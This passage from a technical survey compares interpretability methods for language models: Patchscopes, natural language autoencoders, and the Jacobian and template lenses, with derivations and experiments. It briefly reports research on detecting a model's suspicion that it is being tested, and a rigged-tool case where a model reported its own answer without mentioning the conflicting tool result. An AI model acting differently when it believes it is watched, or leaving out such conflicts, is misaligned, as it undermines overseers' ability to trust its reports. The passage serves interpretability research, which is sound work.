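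The researchers also used the formula to edit GPT2-XL without computing a gradient. They ran the model once, took the activations of one MLP's neurons at the last token, and added their outer product with the target's row $u_w$ to $W_{\text{out}}$. On 1,000 factual prompts, this changed the answer about as reliably as established editing methods. But compared with ROME, one of those methods, the change carried over less well to paraphrases and affected more unrelated prompts.

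The backward signal helps with joint effects because backpropagation passes it through all the later layers, so it reflects how they would respond to a small change in the MLP's output. However, the result depends on the chosen target and shows how training would change the layer, not what the layer contributed to the original answer. Katz and colleagues' derivation leaves out attention and LayerNorm. Readouts from early layers are also often unclear, as with the ordinary logit lens.

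### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, built a general framework around moving a vector into another run. The analyst takes a vector from one prompt, optionally transforms it with a function $f$, and inserts it at a chosen position and layer of a second prompt:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{\ell}\big).$$

The second run then continues from layer $\ell^*$, possibly in a different model. The logit lens is the special case in which $f$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\ell^*$ is the last layer, so only the final decoding remains. The tuned lens is the same except that $f$ is a trained affine map. The second prompt doesn't affect the output of either lens. It matters in Future Lens, which inserts the vector at the layer it came from.

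Running the remaining layers can distinguish the two versions of the earlier "piano" and "trumpet" example. If the last layer rotates the vector, it will rotate it in the second run too, and the answer will be "trumpet". If the last layer instead fetches information from another position, we wouldn't expect "trumpet", because the new prompt doesn't contain that information.

To estimate the next token, the researchers used prompts that repeat random tokens, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; x →", and inserted the vector at "x". From layer 10 onward, the resulting predictions matched the model's final choice more often than those of the logit lens or a tuned lens in all four models tested, including LLaMA2 13B and Pythia 12B. The researchers trained their tuned lens to match the final residual vector instead of the final distribution, so the comparison doesn't directly test Belrose and colleagues'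 version.

Other prompts can be used to extract particular information. For example, to test whether GPT-J's vector for "States" in "United States" encodes the country's largest city, one can insert it at "x" in "The largest city in x". Across twelve tasks, this method was significantly more accurate than a trained linear classifier on six and significantly less accurate on one. It identified a country's currency with 51.0% accuracy, compared with 17.7% for the classifier. But the comparison favoured Ghandeharioun and colleagues' method. A readout counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of $\ell^*$, while the classifier had a single guess and often fewer than 40 training examples.

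Such an answer also doesn't prove that the vector contained it. The model can produce "dollar" from a vector that only identifies the United States, because the layers after the insertion can look up the currency. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information. Their method therefore supports only the weaker claim that the model can work out the answer from the vector.

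This is less of a problem when the analyst only wants to know what a vector refers to. With a prompt that asks for short descriptions, the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" gave "Country in the United Kingdom" in the first two layers of Vicuna 13B. By layer 5 it gave the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 it gave Diana herself. The readings track several layers jointly combining the words of a name, but they don't identify the components involved.

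The researchers also used a transplant to repair reasoning errors. To name "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", a model must first identify Microsoft. They moved the vector from the end of the question to the end of "the current CEO of". On 46 questions whose two steps Vicuna could answer separately, accuracy rose from 19.57% to 50%. Adding "Let's think step by step" gave 35.71%, but the model had only 20 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer. The 50% counts a question as solved if any pair of layers works, so a repair often exists, but an analyst might not find it. The result still suggests that some of the failures come from how the steps connect. For instance, the model may identify the company too late for the layers that look up its CEO.

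When a reading makes no sense, it is hard to know why. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses*, a university course page, that the first model, the second model or the prompt could be at fault. They suggest inserting the same vector into several models.

### Natural language autoencoders

A later group of methods, which includes LatentQA, fine-tunes a language model to describe activations by answering questions about them. The training examples need known answers, such as an instruction researchers put in the prompt, so training covers only what someone already knows how to label. Barez and colleagues discuss LatentQA alongside Patchscopes and the lenses.

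Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for such labels. Their method, published by Anthropic in May 2026, trains two language models together:

1. The verbaliser receives a residual vector $h$ in place of a token embedding and writes a description $z$, usually several short paragraphs.
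2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector $R(z)$.
3. Training reduces the average of $\|h - R(z)\|^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one $h$ comes from. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without further preparation, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each vector.

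They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average vector and 1 if it makes no errors. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. But the loss doesn't require the description to be true. A verbaliser that quoted the prompt could do well, because the reconstructor could process the quoted words much as the original model did. A high score therefore doesn't show that the description names an intermediate concept, such as Mars in the earlier example.

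For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions directly. In five tests with known answers, such as whether the description reveals a user's occupation, accuracy improved over training for three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests don't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the text.

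Paraphrasing or reordering the descriptions, or translating them into French, reduced the variance explained only slightly. If the two models had developed a private code, these changes should have destroyed the information in the descriptions, so the result is good evidence that most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Many of the verbaliser's specific claims are false, however, and training did not make false claims less frequent. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These checks covered only claims about the text, and claims about the model's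 reasoning could have a different error rate.

Researchers can test whether a description has a causal role by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions and added the difference to the residual stream. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse", so it is useful to compare a second experiment in which the edited word was not a possible answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than adding a random vector did.

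Claims that a model suspects it is being tested are harder to check, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. The researchers compared test prompts with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and steered the model's activations. In each case, mentions of testing in the descriptions rose or fell as expected. The steering test is the most informative of the three, because the first two comparisons also change the text, so a verbaliser that only summarised the text could pass them.

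Independent evidence is more convincing in individual cases. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found some. Anthropic ran all of these checks itself, but it has released its code, along with trained describers for several open models.

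A description covers the whole residual vector at one layer and position, so it includes the combined result of the earlier components but doesn't identify which of them produced it or what later ones do with it. In one test, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Only an attribution graph showed that the model drew on both numbers when it replied, and more strongly on its own.

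## The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens often gives the model's answer before the model has worked it out, because its training rewards any match with the output. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses derivatives instead of training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it with one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb E_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}^{\ell}_t = W_U\, N\big(J_\ell\, h_t^{\ell}\big).$$

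The expression in brackets is the Jacobian of the final residual vector at position $t'$ with respect to the intermediate vector at position $t$. It measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ would change the final vector at the same position or a later one. The lens averages this Jacobian over positions and prompts, and uses the resulting fixed $d \times d$ matrix in place of all the layers after $\ell$. The readout lists the words that the intermediate vector would make the model more likely to say, now or later, in a typical context.

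For example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed across the layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and finally to the next piece of "crookedly". "Nine" is an intermediate concept, since it appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

The logit lens is the special case $J_\ell = I$. In the earlier "piano" and "trumpet" example, it decodes $(7,1)$ as "piano" whatever the last layer does. If the last layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, its Jacobian is the rotation matrix, so the Jacobian lens decodes $(-1,7)$ as "trumpet". If the last layer instead adds $(-8,6)$ from another position with a fixed attention pattern, the added vector doesn't depend on $(7,1)$, so the Jacobian is $I$ and the readout is "piano". This fairly describes the vector before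 the new information is added. A tuned lens can give "trumpet" in both cases.

The Jacobian lens also doesn't need every layer to use the same coordinates. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) consider changing the coordinates at layer $\ell$ with an invertible matrix $M$ and having the later layers undo the change, so that the model's outputs stay the same. The vector $h$ becomes $Mh$ and the averaged Jacobian becomes $J_\ell M^{-1}$, so their product is still $J_\ell h$. The logit lens would decode $Mh$ itself and could give completely different words.

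### Computing the matrix

The algorithm needs only ordinary backpropagation:

1. Run the model on a passage of 128 tokens and save its residual vectors.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final vector and add up its values at all positions.
3. Backpropagate from this sum to every layer. Since tokens can't attend to later ones, the derivative at position $t$ includes only the effects on position $t$ and those after it.
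4. Average the derivatives over $t$. This gives one row of $J_\ell$ for each layer.
5. Repeat for the other coordinates, then average the matrices over all the passages.

Step 2 sums over the target positions, while the formula averages over them. If every pair of positions counts equally, summing only makes the matrix 64.5 times as large for passages of 128 tokens, and the final normalisation cancels this factor.

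Each passage takes $d$ backward passes, and each pass covers all the layers. For a model of width 4,096, the 1,000 passages that Gurnee and colleagues used by default would need about 4.1 million backward passes, which software can run in batches, while ten passages would need about 41,000. Once the lens is computed, each readout takes one extra matrix multiplication. The default lens uses 128,000 tokens, compared with about 66 million for a tuned lens, but each token takes far more computation.

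### How the later components enter together

The Jacobian accounts for the later components jointly. Let $G^k$ be the derivative of everything that layer $k$ adds with respect to that layer's input, for all positions at once. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial h^{L}}{\partial h^{\ell}} = (I+G^{L})\cdots(I+G^{\ell+1}) = I + \sum_{k} G^{k} + \sum_{k>j} G^{k}G^{j} + \cdots .$$

The logit lens keeps only the first term. The single $G^k$ terms are the later layers' separate responses to the change. The products are the layers' responses to one another, as when one layer cancels part of what an earlier layer added. Each $G^k$ includes shifts in attention patterns, the slopes of the MLP's activation functions and changes in the normalisation divisors.

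Averaging each layer separately and then multiplying the averages would not give the same result. Suppose two later layers both have a slope of 2 in one context and 0 in another, and the two contexts are equally common. The average of the product is 2, but the product of the averages is 1.

The Jacobian leaves out only the final normalisation, because the derivative stops at the final residual vector. The lens applies this normalisation afterwards, with a divisor computed from $J_\ell h$.

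In the worked example with one head and one MLP, the stream after the head is $(2,1)$. The logit lens gives a logit of 1.265 there because it ignores the MLP, which is about to subtract half of the first coordinate. The Jacobian of the MLP step includes that response:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

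The logit is now 1, the same as the model's. But the lens uses a matrix averaged over contexts. Suppose the first coordinate is negative in half of all contexts. The ReLU is off in those contexts, so the top left entry averages 0.75 and the readout gives 1.18. The averaged matrix corrects for what the MLP typically does, so it is no longer exact for this input. The frozen map in TensorLens is exact, but only for the input it was computed from.

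### What averaging removes

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to output a concept's name and how it uses that concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average over many prompts to isolate the general tendency.

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates. The middle layers store the concept of Mars in the first, while the unembedding reads "Mars" from the second and "yes" from the third. In every context, later layers copy the first coordinate into the second. When the question is "Is the fourth planet red?", they also add twice the first coordinate to the third. When it is "Is the fourth planet larger than the Earth?", they subtract the same amount. The two Jacobians and their average are

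$$J_{\text{red}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 2&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{larger}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 1&1&0\\ -2&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{average}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the intermediate vector is $(1,0,0)$, the scores before normalisation are:

| Matrix | "Mars" | "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| $J_{\text{red}}$ | 1 | 2 |
| $J_{\text{larger}}$ | 1 | −2 |
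| average | 1 | 0 |
| identity (logit lens) | 0 | 0 |

With the first question's own Jacobian, the top word is the answer. In the average Jacobian, the opposite effects on "yes" cancel, and the top word is the name of the concept. The concept doesn't show up in the logit lens because it isn't yet in a coordinate that the unembedding uses.

The cancellation works only if the uses of a concept vary enough across the prompts. If a concept nearly always leads to the same next word, that word will remain after averaging. A concept can also be missing from the readout if it influences many answers but doesn't, on average, make its own name more likely.

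Normalisation is another reason to average Jacobians across contexts. As with RMSNorm earlier, multiplying a prompt's own Jacobian by its own vector $h$ would give zero for the next attention layer's response. Jacobians from other contexts generally avoid this because they were computed at vectors that point in other directions.

### Derivatives and regression

Regression can also produce a linear map from intermediate vectors to final ones. It finds the matrix that predicts the final vectors with the smallest squared error over many texts. The tuned lens is similar, but it is trained to match the output distribution.

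To see how the two approaches can differ, suppose a coordinate $h$ is 1 in the 1% of contexts about Mars and 0 in the rest. The residual stream carries $h$ to the end, where it raises the score for "Mars". A later neuron also computes $2\,\text{ReLU}(h-0.5)$ and adds the result to the score for "red".

The neuron outputs 1 whenever $h$ is 1 and 0 whenever $h$ is 0, so regression gives a slope of 1 for "red". But the neuron's derivative is 2 in the contexts about Mars and 0 in all the others, so its average is 0.02. When $h$ is 1, regression gives both "Mars" and "red" a score of 1, while the averaged derivative gives "Mars" a score of 1 and "red" a score of 0.02.

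Regression therefore mixes a concept with whatever the later layers usually compute from it. The averaged derivative stays closer to what the vector already contains, because a tiny push towards Mars in a text about something else is too weak to trigger most of that computation. Regression also picks up information that tends to arrive from other positions at the same time, as in the version of the "trumpet" example where attention brings in the answer.

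The size of this advantage depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average of the present and future final vectors as a function $f(h)$ of the intermediate vector. If $h$ has mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and probability density $p$, the best regression slope and the averaged Jacobian are

$$W^* = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad \mathbb E\big[J_f(h)\big] = -\,\mathbb E\big[f(h)\,\nabla \log p(h)^{\top}\big].$$

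The second formula comes from integration by parts. If $h$ is Gaussian, $\nabla\log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and substituting this shows that the two matrices are equal. This is a form of Stein's lemma, and it holds however non-linear the later layers are, as long as $f$ is smooth and doesn't grow too fast. The slopes in the Mars example differ because $h$ takes only two values, so its distribution is far from Gaussian.

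Yan and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future outputs. Their algebra is right, but it doesn't show how close the approximation is in a real model. If concepts are usually absent and occasionally strong, like Mars in the example, the approximation could be poor. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in most layers the Jacobian lens predicts the next token worse than even the logit lens. This is some evidence against interpreting the lens as a forecast, though the lens targets all future positions and lacks the constant term that a regression would have.

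### Which derivatives to average

Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the lens on Sonnet 4.5 and got fairly similar results. Their default version takes derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. They suspect the last layer mainly adjusts next-token probabilities. Taking the mean of these derivatives recovered intermediate concepts slightly better than the other versions did.

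Another version freezes the attention patterns by blocking the derivatives through queries and keys. Only changes in the value vectors are then included, which separates what a head moves from where it attends. Ablating the lens's directions can then change the model's output more, which indicates a stronger causal effect. This may be because shifts in attention depend so much on the particular text that they mostly add noise to the average.

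They also tried using only the present position ($t'=t$) or only future ones ($t'>t$). Future positions matter for a concept that the model won't name immediately. For instance, "Mars" is unlikely to be the next word after "the fourth planet", but the model may well need it later in the sentence.

With only 10 prompts, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved it modestly. Leaving out the first few tokens of each passage, or positions followed by punctuation, didn't help noticeably.

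Yan and colleagues suggest choosing the position pairs by the size of their Jacobians. They define the energy of a pair as

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\|\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right\|^2 .$$

In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the energy, especially in later layers. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a nearby one, which Yan and colleagues call "short horizons". Others involved a few positions, the "sparse concepts" of the title, that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

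They built several lenses from the same 200 examples, using different sets of pairs, and tested them on six kinds of tasks with known intermediate concepts. The table gives averages over the tasks. The first measure counts how many consecutive layers, going back from the last, have the actual next token at the top of the readout. The second counts the combinations of layer and position where an intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens.

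| Pairs used | Layers with the next token on top | Places with the concept in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| present position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| future positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the second measure by about 18%. The largest gain was on the multilingual tasks, where the count rose from 40.07 to 48.40. On multi-step factual questions it fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. The count also rises when a lens shows the same concept in more places, so a higher count doesn't prove that the lens found concepts in more prompts. The filter is promising and takes little compute, but the evidence comes from one model in work that Yan and colleagues describe as unfinished.

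Splitting the pairs into present and future ones was meant to separate next-token prediction from concept recovery. Removing the present position weakened both, and keeping only that position still recovered most of the concepts. The two kinds of information therefore overlap more than the pattern of energies suggested.

### The J-space

The lens gives every token $w$ a direction at each layer, $v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row in $W_U$. With the final divisor held fixed, as in direct logit attribution, $v_w$ is the direction that raises $w$'s logit fastest on average. Because a model has many more tokens than dimensions, these vectors can usually be combined to make any residual vector, so being a combination of them doesn't set a residual vector apart.

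Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that are sums of positive multiples of a few token directions, usually at most 25. For example, suppose three tokens have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ in a two-dimensional stream. If we allow only one token at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The point on these rays nearest to $(2,1)$ is $(2,0)$, which accounts for 4/5 of the vector's squared length. The remainder, $(0,1)$, is the vector's non-J-space component.

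They chose the number of directions in a real model by adding tokens one at a time until another token improved the match no more than a random direction would. The median number was close to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle layers. At that number, the token directions explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what the same number of random directions did.

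Most of what a residual vector contains therefore lies outside the J-space. To identify it, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that split a residual vector into many features. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of the features were concentrated on a few token directions. Features outside the J-space mainly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

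A small share of the variance doesn't imply a small effect on the output. The share also depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching some coordinates and having the next layer undo it would change the share without changing what the model does. Murphy and Brostow point out that only the effect of a change on the logits is independent of the coordinates.

The figure of 25 isn't a count of separate ideas either, because the readout seems to represent a category by listing its members. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones appeared among the top 25 tokens in any middle or later layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at a time. When they came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet.

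Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

### Unreadable early layers

In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the vectors in these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content but the lens can't decode it.

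There is evidence for both explanations. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the residual vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. They measured this without the lens, so something in the model itself changes at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful.

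However, an averaged derivative should be less accurate when more layers follow. Yan and colleagues estimated two errors in Qwen3-8B, one from the nonlinearity of the later layers and one from the activations not being Gaussian. Both errors shrank towards the end of the model, which fits this explanation. Their total is harder to interpret because it adds a squared prediction error to the squared size of a matrix, so it depends on the scale of the activations.

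Murphy and Brostow's results also support this. They compared how 23 language models from five families arrange the same 1,456 words, using a similarity score where 1 means the same arrangement. Between families, the unembedding vectors had an average score of 0.64. The Jacobian lens's token directions averaged 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers. Carrying the vectors back through the whole model to the first layer made them less alike, which could mean that the average Jacobian is mostly noise that far from the output.

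### No account of which component wrote a concept

The lens decodes the joint result of all earlier components and averages over all paths through the later ones. It doesn't show which component added a concept or which later component will use it. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified how concepts enter the J-space.

They found some of the components that move concepts between positions, but needed other methods to do so. They searched the weights for attention heads that copy token directions strongly and without mixing them up, selected the top 1% of heads in the middle and later layers, and set their outputs to zero. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the readout remained, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.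 These heads evidently help to maintain the readout, but the experiment removed them as a group, so it doesn't show what each one does.

The readout is also only a list of tokens, so it doesn't show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related when all three appear. At some positions the top tokens make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

### Single tokens and the template lens

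The Jacobian lens can name a concept only if a single token stands for it. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so an analyst has to guess the rest. The derivative doesn't extend easily to words of more than one token, because the probability of the second token depends on the model having already produced the first.

Gurnee and colleagues' partial remedy is the template lens. They had Claude write short passages for each of about 12,700 common words, so that the word would come naturally next but didn't appear in the passage. They then ran the model on these passages and averaged the residual vectors at the last position. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, the word's direction is

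$$t_w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score for a word is the product of its direction with the residual vector, so no unembedding is necessary.

On 126 multi-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens became much less reliable as the concepts got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length and was comparable to the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts.

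But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Stein's lemma helps explain why. If the activations were Gaussian and determined the next word on their own, $t_w$ would point in the same direction as the average derivative of the word's probability. Otherwise, $t_w$ is a direction that distinguishes texts where the word comes next from other texts, and it can reflect any clue that the word is coming. Regression has the same weakness in the Mars example.

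The lens has other faults. The analyst has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, so the whole list takes millions. Even when the word the model produced next was on the list, it was among the lens's top ten in the final layer only 67% of the time. A few words ranked highly in many texts where they seemed irrelevant, so the researchers filtered them out.

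A further extension, the oracle lens, produces short phrases and is not limited to a fixed list. At a line of faulty code, for instance, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. It requires fine-tuning two additional language models, so it lacks the main practical advantage of the Jacobian lens.

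## How the lenses compare on the same tests

To compare lenses fairly, researchers need prompts for which they know what the readout should contain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six sets of such prompts, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens and designed these tests, so it matters which kinds of readout score well on each one.

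### Known intermediate concepts

The six sets cover multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires the model to work out an intermediate concept. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Each concept is a single token, and the researchers chose in advance the position where they would look for it.

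Their measure, pass@k, is the share of concepts that appear among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. Suppose a concept's best rank over all layers is 1 on one prompt, 10 on two others and 500 on a fourth. Then pass@1 is 25%, and pass@10 and pass@100 are both 75%. The overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to 100 in this example, the curve is at 0.25 for the first half of the log scale and 0.75 for the second, so the score is 0.5.

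The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations, but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the output is unlikely to show the concept.

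The test was very unlikely to favour the tuned lens, because the right answer is never the model's own output. A lens that reproduced that output perfectly would score zero at $k=1$.

Counting a concept at any layer also gives each lens many chances to find it. With readouts from 25 layers, as in most of the paper, a lens can list up to 250 different tokens per prompt at $k=10$. A lens whose readout changes with depth therefore has more chances than one that repeats the same forecast. Pass@k doesn't penalize wrong tokens, so it doesn't measure false positives.

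The same rule may hide part of the difference between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. Both pass the test on the earlier question about Mars, although only the Jacobian lens is readable in the earlier layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but below layer 58 (the paper numbers layers by percentage of the model's depth) it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea", where the Jacobian lens already gave "color".

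### Ablations and swaps

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the concepts in each lens's readout. They removed the residual vector's component along the lens's direction for the intermediate concept, then measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction.

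This suggests that the model relies more on the Jacobian lens's directions, but a large change in the output isn't necessarily the right change, because removing a direction that carries several kinds of information could disturb the output for other reasons.

Swapping two concepts makes a more specific prediction. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for the original concept, $v_s$, and its replacement, $v_t$. The swap is

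$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amounts of the two directions that together best match $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps those amounts. For example, suppose $v_s=(1,0,0)$, $v_t=(1,1,0)$ and $h=(3,1,5)$. Then $h$ contains 2 of $v_s$ and 1 of $v_t$, plus 5 in the third coordinate, which neither direction uses. After the swap it contains 1 of $v_s$ and 2 of $v_t$, and the third coordinate is unchanged, so $h'=(3,2,5)$.

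In the question about webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Swaps using the Jacobian lens's directions changed the top answer to the one implied by the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using the logit or tuned lens's directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

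In Sonnet 4.5, swapping concepts such as "spider" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping answers such as "8". This suggests that swapping the concepts doesn't work only by swapping the answers, as it might if the direction for "spider" already included some of the direction for "8". In that case, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

Swaps work better for some concepts than for others. In another experiment, the researchers applied the same swap to different questions about one thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The top answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers.

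Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present beforehand. The model may handle small numbers without using these directions, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. A failed swap therefore doesn't rule out that the model is using the concept.

### What the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues also used swaps to test whether the Jacobian lens's directions control what a model reports. They told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. In one trial, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model output "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, the model output "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the swap moved the replacement into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They used only replacements that weren't in the top ten before the swap.

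Some success is unsurprising, because each lens direction is defined by how much it promotes a word on average. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with concept vectors computed without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the residual vector after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into its J-space part, using 16 token directions, and the remainder.

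Swapping the J-space parts moved the replacement into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, though the J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate for swapping the remainders fell from 5% to zero. This suggests that the remainders' small effect depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

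The contrast is large partly because of how the experiment was designed. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, but the J-space part is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The scaling therefore made the J-space part much stronger relative to the remainder than it would be in an ordinary run. The split also puts directions that promote words into the J-space part, so we would expect the remainder to be worse at making the model say a word.

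A similar experiment on 90 two-step questions is more informative, because the answer isn't the name of the swapped concept. This time, the researchers estimated each concept's vector from prompts that implied it in different ways. Swapping the J-space parts produced the implied answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainders produced it in 28% of trials, but only 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed.

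This is good evidence that the J-space part matters for reasoning as well as for naming things. But these two experiments examine only the Jacobian lens, so they don't show whether a similar split based on the logit lens would give different results.

### Predicting the next token

The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on how well they match the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens predicts the output best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens in most layers, measured by KL divergence.

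Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's poor agreement with the output as "a feature rather than a defect", because the lens isn't meant to predict the output. That is reasonable, but poor agreement isn't evidence for the lens either, since a random list of tokens would also agree poorly. The evidence for the lens has to come from the concept and intervention tests.

### Agreement between the lenses by layer

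The researchers also compared the lenses on ordinary text by measuring the cosine similarity between the directions that two lenses give the same token, the KL divergence between their readouts, and how often their top tokens matched.

In layers 0 to 33, no two lenses gave similar readouts. The logit and tuned lenses were nearly identical except for the tuned lens's constant term, which made their readouts differ. The Jacobian lens's directions were almost at right angles to those of the other two. Its directions occupy only a small part of the residual stream's dimensions in early layers, which helps explain the difference.

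Between about layers 38 and 58, the similarity between the directions of the Jacobian and logit lenses rose from near zero to around 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely matched. In these layers the Jacobian lens most often found concepts that the logit lens missed.

Between about layers 62 and 92, the logit lens began to show useful intermediate concepts, and its readouts moved steadily closer to the Jacobian lens's. The tuned lens still differed because it kept predicting the output. In the last few layers, all three lenses gave the model's next token, so it matters little which one is used there.

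### Detectors and automated audits

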